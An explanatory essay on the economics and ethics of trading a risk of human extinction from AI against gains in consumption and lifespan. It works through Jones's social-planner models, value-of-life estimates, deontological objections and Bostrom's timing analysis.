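# Whether Human Extinction Can Be Priced Against Consumption Gains

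## What the trade is and the ideas needed to judge it

In economics, consumption means all the goods and services that people use, from food and housing to medicine and travel. New technology does most to raise it over the long run, but a few technologies may also carry some chance of killing everyone. Economics and moral philosophy both bear on whether a rise in consumption could ever justify that risk, how large a risk it could justify, and whether anyone has the right to take it for everyone else.

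Suppose a company can build a technology that has a 99% chance of making everyone on Earth permanently five times richer and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Nobody can test it on a small scale first or opt out, so all eight billion people would share the risk as well as the possible gain. Should the company build it?

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts from a much smaller gamble with the same odds. A taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a bridge that has begun to lift, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The same verdict doesn't automatically apply to the plain case, because saving five minutes is trivial, whereas fivefold riches would end poverty and prevent many early deaths in most of the world. Häggström replies that the loss also grows, from four lives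 to eight billion, and that the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all the differences call for more restraint with AI than in the taxi. This seems too quick on the stakes, because the gain and the loss both grow, and economists have tried to work out which grows more.

### Why AI raises the question

People who build AI say it could bring large gains and also endanger humanity. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, but he also listed risks, including loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for bioterrorism. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company told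 investors that the technology could bring leaps in curing diseases and raise productivity in every sector, but that without enough safeguards it could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that the company also acknowledged that people hold this concern even "within our organization".

A share prospectus is weak evidence about the size of a risk, since companies list any risk that shareholders might later sue over. Some researchers have given direct estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This was his own judgement, posted on X, and many people in the field would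 give a far lower figure. But other experts and public figures also take the risk seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which they backed, places extinction from AI in the same class of problem as pandemics and nuclear war.

At least one technology before AI raised fears of human extinction. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated, found this very unlikely, and closed their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test without knowing, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

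Amodei himself dislikes this framing. Nolan gives his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity as 10% to 25%, but Amodei had already backed away from such figures in a CNN interview that September. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports him saying that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy, and that the danger depends on which path the industry takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds, arguing that careful builders can make the risks very small. This is a fair point about how to act, but he grants in the same passage that nobody can bring the risk to precisely zero, so someone still has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk that remains.

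There are also serious doubts about whether anyone can give a trustworthy number (Häggström thinks nobody has one for new AI models). We can set those doubts aside and assume, for the sake of argument, that the benefit and the risk are both real and that somebody can state the risk's probability. If the gamble is wrong even on those assumptions, better forecasting will not justify it.

### Expected value, diminishing value and the price of small risks

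The expected value of a gamble is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $500 has an expected value of $50, so at $40 it is worth buying if expected value is all that matters. Deaths can go into the same kind of sum. Häggström works one out for an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people: on average it kills 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. In the plain case the chance is 1% and the expected toll is 80 million. (No actual outcome has 80 million deaths in it, of course. Either everyone survives the gamble or nobody does.)

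Häggström does not treat his own calculation as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is notoriously unreliable, and decision theorists have long argued about whether it is sound. It resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. This worry is much weaker when the probability is 1%, because people plan around odds like that all the time.

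Häggström also points out that zero risk cannot be the standard. He would not object to a new AI model that had a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation, because he runs a bigger risk of starting some global catastrophe each time he crosses a street. There must then be an extinction cutoff, the highest probability of human extinction at which, on a given view, the gamble is still worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls his own cutoff his "Faust parameter" and sets it at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström declines to name a figure, but places his cutoff far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

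His warning that a cutoff has to cover a whole course of development, rather than a single release, matters more than the number. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for each competitor's. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release, and a long enough series makes extinction nearly certain.

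An expected value calculation also has to multiply the probabilities by the right quantity. Suppose we use money, and count the dead as having none. Then the plain case offers a 99% chance of five times today's consumption, or 4.95 times today's on average. The trade would still look good at a 79% chance of extinction, because 21% of five is 1.05, slightly more than the one we have today. Hardly anyone would accept that, partly because the amount of money people have is a poor measure of how much it benefits them.

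An extra $1,000 a year changes the life of someone who lives on $2,000 but makes little difference to a millionaire. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility means how well off a person is and marginal utility is how much a little more consumption adds to it. They often summarise how quickly it diminishes with one number, γ (gamma), the curvature of utility. If a person's consumption is *c*, the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/*c*^γ. Someone ten times richer gets a tenth as much from that dollar when γ is 1, and a hundredth as much when γ is 2.

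The difference between those two values looks technical and turns out to be large. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year does as much good as going from $40,000 to $80,000, and so on without end. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and the series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never gets past 1. There is a ceiling on what riches can add to a life, and becoming five times richer already delivers 80% of it. Beyond that point a better prize can hardly improve the gamble, while the loss on the other side stays as big as ever. (The ceiling appears for any γ above 1.)

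The calculation also has to include the risk of death itself. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will pay $100 each to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, the VSL is $100 divided by 1/100,000, or $10 million. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death among them, without knowing whose. The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not a price at which anyone would sell their life.

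A crude calculation for the plain case multiplies a VSL of $10 million by a 1% risk of death, giving a cost of $100,000. A person whose income rises from $50,000 to $250,000 gains twice that in the first year alone, so the gamble seems worth taking. This calculation has at least two faults. It values a newly rich person's dollars as highly as when that person was poorer, an error that γ corrects. It also applies a rate observed for tiny risks to a risk a thousand times greater, though people's behavior shows that the rate isn't constant. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death will not accept $10 million to die for certain. Even a perfect VSL would measure only what people give up to lower their own risk while the rest of the world continues. Whether everyone dying at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths is another question.

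In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked under what conditions we should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI.

### Results and wrongs

All of this reasoning is based on consequentialism, the view that an act is right when its results are best. A consequentialist may well refuse the 1% gamble, but only if the sum comes out against it.

Deontology is the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. A standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If only the number of lives mattered, the surgeon should do it. Most people think that this would wrong the patient, and that saving five lives does not make it right. Philosophers use the term "constraint" for a moral rule against doing certain things to people, such as killing them, even when doing so would bring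 about more good. Deontologists can care about results as much as anyone, but they deny that only results matter.

The surgeon is an imperfect model for the plain case because he certainly kills someone, whereas the company very probably kills nobody. If constraints ruled out every act with some chance of killing a stranger, they would rule out driving to work. So it takes a separate argument to get from a constraint against killing to a constraint against exposing people to a 1% risk of death. Still, the two ways of thinking differ in practice, which is easiest to see when people who refuse the gamble are asked what would change their minds. One person might accept it at a tenth of the risk or for twice the benefit, while another might say they would have accepted it if they had been asked first.

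### An infinite price, no price, or no right to pay

People who reject the trade tend to make one of three claims, and often make more than one at once: that extinction has an infinite price, that it has no price, or that it has a price nobody may pay on other people's behalf. Each claim can succeed or fail separately.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss puts survival and consumption on the same scale, but means that no finite gain could make up for any chance of extinction, however small. We could then no longer use expected losses to distinguish a bad gamble from a much worse one, because a 1% chance and a 50% chance of an infinite loss both have an infinite expected loss. This approach also gives no particular reason against building AI. Humanity might die out from an asteroid or a pandemic even if nobody builds it, so every option is infinitely bad.

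Lexical priority is a tidier way to get the same effect. Under this rule, no amount of a lesser good can outweigh any loss of a higher one. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter counts only when the first letters are the same. If survival comes first and consumption second, a 99.1% chance of survival in poverty beats a 99.0% chance in luxury. The rule at least ranks a 1% risk of extinction as better than a 50% risk, but it is very demanding. If Häggström is right that crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and staying in carries a slightly smaller one, then he should stay in, however much he would gain by crossing. Lexical priority also still ranks outcomes, so it would require a government to impose any amount of hardship on people for a tiny increase in safety, which a constraint might well forbid.

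Someone who denies that extinction has a price is claiming that survival and consumption are incommensurable. Two goods are incommensurable when no common scale measures both, so that neither need be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Many people would say this of a friendship and a sum of money. Refusing to sell a friendship for $50,000 does not mean valuing it at $50,001, or at infinity, because anyone who makes the offer has misunderstood what a friendship is. If survival and consumption are incommensurable, the question of how much richer we would have to be to justify risking extinction has no answer. This would not forbid the gamble, but it would remove one way of justifying it, and anyone who wants to go ahead or to stop would need some other reason.

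The claim about entitlement is compatible with far more of the economists' view. It can hold even if there is a common scale and a correct price, and even if the plain case is a bargain. Suppose a man sells his neighbour's house while she is away, gets 50% more than it is worth, and gives her all the money. She has gained from the sale, but he has still wronged her because the house was not his to sell. On this view, the company wrongs people in the same way, because their lives are not its to trade. Häggström's taxi driver is reckless but does ask his passengers, whereas Häggström observes that the head of OpenAI has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the world's eight billion people.

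Two changes to the plain case show how the claims differ. If the risk falls from 1% to 10⁻³⁰, a person who gives extinction an infinite price must still refuse, while most people who object on grounds of entitlement would accept the risk, as they accept the risk from their neighbours' driving. If the risk stays at 1% but every person on Earth freely agrees to run it, the objection from entitlement loses most of its force, while the infinite price does not change. Neither change helps someone who thinks survival and consumption share no scale, because they still cannot weigh one against the other. Opponents of that view reply that people trade safety against money every day and so set a price, whether or not they name it.

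## The economic case for weighing extinction against consumption

Economists can estimate what a year of life is worth compared with a year's spending by looking at people's choices, such as a driver paying extra for better brakes or a roofer taking a dangerous job for higher pay. They can then use that estimate in a model of a technology that might make everyone rich or kill everyone.

Jones (2023) takes this approach in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper that became his 2024 article. He tries to find out which assumptions determine whether AI is worth the risk, without claiming to know the answer. He admits that the yearly risks in his first model are "completely made up". The answer depends heavily on γ, the curvature of utility.

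### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a social planner, a single decision-maker who maximises everyone's expected welfare. The planner controls an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year it runs, but also has a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone that year. The planner chooses how many years, *T*, to run the AI before switching it off for good. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so humanity either dies immediately or lives on at the new level of consumption forever.

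After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). Let *u*(*c*) be the utility a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. The planner then picks the *T* that makes this as large as possible:

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

(The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't change the best *T*.)

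Consider the decision to run the AI for one more year. The planner takes a probability δ of losing *u*(*c*), which is an expected loss of δ × *u*(*c*). In return consumption rises by *g* × *c*, and each extra unit of it is worth the marginal utility *u*′(*c*), so the gain is *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). The planner should carry on while the gain is larger than the loss and stop when they are equal. Rearranging gives Jones's rule:

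*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

*v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing utility by marginal utility converts it into money, and dividing that by *c* converts it into years of consumption. *v*(*c*) rises as people get richer because their marginal utility falls. The planner runs the AI until *v*(*c*) reaches *g*/δ, the growth gain divided by the yearly extinction risk.

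Jones estimates today's value of *v* from a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 for each year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

Now suppose *g* is 10%, five times the average US growth rate over the past 150 years, and δ is 1%. The ratio *g*/δ is then 10, which exceeds today's *v* of 6, so the planner switches the AI on.

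When γ is 1, *v* rises one-for-one with the natural logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. By comparison, American income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. A 55-fold increase takes 40 years at 10% annual growth, and a 1% annual risk of extinction over those years leaves a 67% chance of survival. The planner therefore accepts about a 1-in-3 risk of ending humanity to make people 55 times richer.

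When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner now stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never uses the AI, whatever γ is. This happens whenever the yearly risk exceeds 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones points out that our uncertainty about the risk surely includes both 1% and 2%, which at γ = 1 is the difference between a 55-fold gain and an immediate shutdown.

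More strangely, the rule implies that at γ = 1 a safer AI leads the planner to accept a higher total risk. If δ is cut to 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, until consumption has grown more than a millionfold, at a total risk of about 50%. At γ = 2, the same cut leads the planner to stop after 11 years, with consumption tripled and a total risk of about 5%.

The simple model also favours using the AI, because consumption in it grows only when the AI is running. An online extension of Jones's model, written for effective altruists, adds 2% growth in the years when the AI is off. In the case where this matters most, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case the planner no longer uses the AI at all. In the other cases the change is modest, because 2% growth is a poor substitute for very fast growth.

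### Why infinite riches add so little

The large gap between γ = 1 and γ = 2 comes from the ceiling on utility. At γ = 2, with today's *v* set at 6, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*. An average American now gets 6, and no amount of consumption could raise that above 7. Extinction would therefore take away 6 units of utility per year of life, while even infinite wealth would add only 1.

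A 1% risk for a fivefold gain still passes this test. Becoming five times richer raises utility from 6 to 6.8, so a planner who expects no other growth would accept a risk of up to about 12%. A ceiling makes the planner cautious about large risks without ruling out a 1% risk for a very large gain.

Jones's second model is closer to the plain case. The planner chooses between adopting the AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, and continuing without it at 2% growth. The highest extinction risk the planner would accept depends on the model's assumptions.

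The largest possible gain from AI is infinite consumption from the first day. If γ is 2 and there were no other growth, the planner would be choosing between 6 for certain and a gamble on 7, and would be indifferent if the chance of extinction were 1/7. But ordinary growth would gradually bring people closer to the ceiling of 7 anyway. Jones discounts the future at an effective 2% a year, half of it to allow for ordinary deaths. At that rate, 2% growth closes half of the gap without AI. AI adds only the other half, so the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2, or about 7%.

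The general formula, with *r* for the effective discount rate and *g*₀ for growth without AI, is:

cutoff = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*v*) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*g*₀/*r*)

At γ = 3 it gives 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%. Jones's main results for consumption alone are as follows.

| γ | Consumption gain in the simple model (δ = 1%) | Total risk accepted for it | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
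| 1 | 55-fold | 33% | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

(The two cutoffs in the first row are for γ = 1.01. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.)

With γ at 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk by only about two percentage points. The cutoff falls when the planner gives the future more weight. Lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% reduces the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because the planner is then risking an endless future for a limited gain. These figures assume that AI makes people richer without helping them live longer. Jones accepts much larger risks when AI also lowers death rates.

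### Which curvature is right

Jones does not believe the result for γ = 1 (log utility). In *AI and Economic Growth*, at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) recalled learning from the 1-in-3 figure that "I'm not log utility at all", since he would never take such a chance. In the paper he calls the willingness to risk almost certain annihilation for infinite consumption "unappealing".

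Jones starts from the judgment that the gamble is a bad one and infers that γ must be above 1. I think most people would agree with his judgment. This is a good way to learn about one's own preferences, but the model can't then be used as independent evidence that the gamble is bad. A large literature in macroeconomics also concentrates on values above 1, which supports Jones's inference, though raising γ from 2 to 3 still more than halves the cutoffs.

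In principle, researchers could also estimate γ from how the value of life changes with income. The model predicts that someone who is 10% richer than the average American should value a year of life about 12% more if γ is 1, 23% more if it is 2, and 35% more if it is 3. But Hammitt (2017), who studied how to apply VSL estimates from rich countries to poorer ones, concluded that the effect of income is "large and poorly quantified". So economists have trouble measuring γ, the parameter that matters most in deciding whether a 5% risk of extinction is acceptable.

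Tolerance for risk may also differ from person to person. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He also cautions that his results don't predict what will happen or prescribe what to do.

The gamble is also less attractive if the benefits arrive later than the risks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only slowly because tasks not yet automated hold the economy back. He thinks the dangers could arrive sooner, since one skilled attack on the financial system or a virology lab could do enormous harm. If infinite consumption came after 25 years instead of immediately, and the risk still fell at the start, the cutoff at γ = 2 would drop from about 7% to under 3%.

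Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. With γ at 2, a 5% risk is slightly above the cutoff for 10% growth, and a 10% risk is too high even for infinite consumption. With γ at 3, both risks are far too high. (Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2%, reached by a different route, is almost the same as Jones's cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 3.) Someone who puts a finite price on extinction should therefore still refuse the gamble if they trust the survey, want only the extra consumption and have a γ of 3.

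### How much to spend on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much a country should spend to make extinction less likely. At the same prices, the case for caution is even clearer.

Jones first compares AI risk with Covid-19. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people stopped going out and businesses closed. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones accepts that the analogy has many limitations and that 4% may not have been the right amount. But in 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used an early death rate estimate of 0.44% to calculate that society would have been willing to give up about 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, which would make the actual sacrifice modest.

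Like the crude calculation for the plain case, the second comparison uses the VSL directly and values avoiding a 1% risk at the same $100,000 a person. This is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000, but the payment protects all the years a person has left, so it makes sense to spread it out. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, spreading the payment over that period comes to around 5% of GDP a year.

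Spending this much would be worthwhile only if it removed all of the risk. Jones's model therefore multiplies three factors: how much an extra 1% of spending reduces the risk, how large the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives compared with a year's consumption. With deliberately low values for each, he gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, which is roughly the share of GDP worth spending.

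Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money could eliminate. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Even though spending is this ineffective, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If money could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9%. These calculations place no value on future generations. When Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population, the share rises to 29.5%.

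Nobody knows the values of these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs widely. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did too little to reduce it. If the risk in the main example were only 0.1%, the best amount would also be zero. So the argument does not justify spending on every danger that could conceivably kill everyone.

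The average of the 10 million simulations is not necessarily the best budget for a real government. Each simulation gives the right answer for a planner who knows how large the risk is and how well spending works, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing either. I would put more weight on the fact that in most of the plausible cases, the right budget is far more than anyone now spends. Jones guessed in his San Francisco talk that AI companies together spend about $1 billion a year on safety, and said that $100 billion would be easy to justify. By the time Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school, his figure had risen to at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

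Growiec and Prettner reached a similar conclusion from a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They considered an extinction risk that grows over time but stays under a tiny limit. Their planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to eliminate it, especially when the planner discounts the future very little and AI brings fast growth. This does not contradict Jones's result that optimal spending is zero for small risks, because Growiec and Prettner asked what eliminating the risk would be worth, while Jones asked how much to spend when money can only reduce it.

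### Whether a price for small risks can cover everyone's death

All of Jones's results rest on a VSL of about $10 million. Such figures often come from the labour market. If lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 for a year of work that kills one in 1,000 of them, the implied VSL is $1 million. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) draws on the economist Peter Dorman's work to object that there is no good evidence that workers get higher wages for deadlier jobs. A lumberjack with no other job to go to may take the risk for no extra pay, and his wage would then reflect his bargaining position more than the value he places on his life.

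Researchers can instead ask people how much they would pay to reduce a risk, but respondents often offer little more for a much larger reduction. According to Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, one possible reason is that the reductions in the questions are too small to mean anything to respondents. If someone would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and also $100 to remove a risk of 2 in 100,000, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $5 million.

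The rate also changes as the risk grows. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* uses the VSL to price disasters but calls it "highly imperfect", since people would pay much more than it implies to avoid a high probability of death. Their wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a risk, but not what they would demand to accept one. A roofer who takes an extra $1,000 for a small chance of a fatal fall will almost certainly live to spend it, and if he dies, his family can spend it. At a 50% risk, he is as likely as not to die before he can enjoy the money. In an extinction, his family would die too, so they couldn't inherit it.

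Jones's models of the gamble use the VSL to set the value of life at today's consumption and the utility function to calculate it at other consumption levels, rather than crudely multiplying $10 million by the probability of extinction. This leaves open whether the function has the right shape so far outside the observed range. Jones fits it to Americans who face everyday risks and then applies it to people 55 times richer who face a 1-in-3 chance of extinction.

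The $100,000 figure extrapolates the VSL linearly. With Jones's earlier figures (γ of 2, consumption of $40,000 and 40 years left to live), a person who had to pay within a single year to remove a 1% risk would give up about $28,000, because each further dollar would come out of food and rent. If the payments were spread over 20 years, the same person would pay about $86,000 in total. So the $100,000 is too high, but not by much if people can pay gradually, as Jones proposes.

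In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) accepts his main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but objects that neither Covid nor the usual settings for the VSL involve extinction. To use them, Jones has to assume that the loss from everyone dying equals the sum of the losses from each person dying separately. People who stay at home in a pandemic also mostly protect themselves, and a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but a country that prevents extinction protects the whole world, including countries that paid nothing. The amount Americans will spend to save some American lives may therefore be a poor guide to what they will spend to save everyone.

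Chevalier tests this on asteroids. In 2022 NASA's DART mission deliberately struck a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier puts the cost of American asteroid defence at a generous $3 billion and guesses that it has halved the risk. Over ten years, this lowers the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000. Among 340 million people, that prevents about 4,000 deaths on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable benchmark is $7.5 million (he reduces the usual $10 million because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives). The United States therefore seems to spend about a tenth of what his method would recommend, even though only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

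Chevalier acknowledges that this calculation is rough. About two-fifths of the risk it counts comes from smaller asteroids that might hit the United States, rather than from one that could end civilisation. The $0.75 million is also an average over all spending so far. If the first few billion dollars bought most of the available safety, the government may have stopped because the next billion would have bought very little, and it could value each life at far more than $0.75 million. She allows for this and still thinks spending is probably low.

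If it is, one explanation she offers is that people really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, which would undermine Jones's benchmark. Others are that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge, or that each country waits for the others to pay. These would leave the benchmark intact, because people can value their lives at $10 million even if their governments protect them badly. I find this second kind of explanation more convincing, since free-riding is common even when nobody doubts that the benefits are worth the cost.

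Jones defends the VSL by arguing that governments cannot avoid using something like it. They have to decide how safe to make a bridge or how much pollution to allow, and in the United States they use a figure of about $10 million per life. Chevalier grants that Jones's figures may be right as a guide to what countries *ought* to spend, provided that extinction is no better or worse than the individual deaths it involves. Jones had already noted this assumption at the end of his first paper. He adds there that many people do not treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that their view could lower his cutoffs.

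## Trading a risk of extinction for longer lives

In Jones's models, an AI that only makes people richer justifies little extinction risk when γ is 2 or more, because the utility of a year of life is limited, however high income rises. But a second century of life at today's income would add as much utility as the first, so an AI that cured cancer and heart disease could justify much more risk than one that only raised incomes.

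Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both are chances of dying. When the AI runs year after year, a person's chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−(δ + *m*)*T*), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and *m* is the yearly risk of dying from anything else. This chance depends only on the sum of the two risks, so an AI that adds half a percentage point to δ and takes half a point off *m* does not change anyone's chance of survival.

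### Halving the death rate

Jones then goes back to the single gamble, with all the extinction risk at the start, and supposes that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. This doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. The cutoffs change as follows.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
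| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The curvature of utility mattered a great deal before, but the results for γ = 2 and γ = 3 now differ little because most of the benefit no longer comes from consumption. The planner's effective discount rate includes the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers it from 2% to 1.5%. An endless series of equally good years is worth 1/0.02 = 50 such years at 2% and 1/0.015 ≈ 67 at 1.5%. The planner would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even if nobody became richer. Higher consumption raises that limit by only a few percentage points.

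Here, giving the future more weight raises the cutoff instead of lowering it. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, reducing the effective discount rate without AI from 2% to 0.55% raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%. The rate with AI is then 0.05%, which makes the future worth eleven times as much as it would be at 0.55%.

Some of this might come from population growth, since fewer deaths with the same birth rate mean ever more people. Jones checks this with a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born every year and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling lifespans still justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%.

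The assumption that nobody would ever halve the death rate without AI is more doubtful. If ordinary medicine would do it after 50 years anyway, the cutoff on the same arithmetic, leaving out consumption, falls from 25% to 16% in the main case and from 91% to 22% when the planner discounts very little. The second drop is larger because such a planner cares most about the distant future, when people would live longer with or without AI. Even so, 16% is far more than the 1% in the plain case.

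### A calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves out consumption and compares lengths of life directly. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, roughly an AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, though more slowly.

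Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count for or against an act. He further limits his analysis to people now alive and leaves the value of future generations for later work.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

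(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 97%. Much smaller gains in lifespan would also justify a small risk. If a launch added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff would still be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 1% risk in the plain case would be offset if the survivors gained just five months.

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the 32nd century the same value as next year. Bostrom's middle case discounts the future at 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. To account for this, he borrows a curvature of 0.26 from health economics, which makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted length to the power 0.74.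 But life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, and he often assumes it would be twice as good.

Bostrom mostly reports how long to wait before launching, but his formulas also give cutoffs for a choice between launching now and never.

| What counts | Cutoff with 1,400 years left after launch | Cutoff with 60 years left after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 33% |
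| Years discounted at 3% | 44% | 15% |
| Discounted years with diminishing value | 35% | 11% |
| The same, if life is also twice as good | 61% | 47% |

With 20 extra years of life, discounting, and diminishing value, the cutoff is 11%. That is close to some estimates of the actual risk, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10%.

A curvature of 0.26 also looks low. Without discounting, someone with that curvature would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining lifespan (17% with 3% discounting). Jones gave up log utility because it implied he should take a gamble he would never take, and many people would refuse this one too.

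The assumption that life becomes twice as good raises the cutoffs a lot, and it implies that people would give up half their remaining years for that better life. In a study that Bostrom himself cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. Superintelligence might offer much more than health, but the other improvements would have to account for nearly all of the doubling.

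Some people think there is a natural limit to how much life is worth having. They take what Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that is not much better. Bostrom disagrees, arguing that extra years seem unappealing because we associate old age with illness, loneliness and decline, which the imagined medicine would remove. This is convincing for at least the first few extra decades. A limit would also have to be quite low to change the undiscounted result. Even if nobody had any use for more than 200 further years, the cutoff would still be nearly 80%.

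### Waiting for a safer launch

Developers could also delay launching AI, rather than launch it today or never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50%, the first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, everyone also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, before the launch, so waiting is worth it. If the risk is only 5%, the first year removes just half a percentage point, so launching at once is better.

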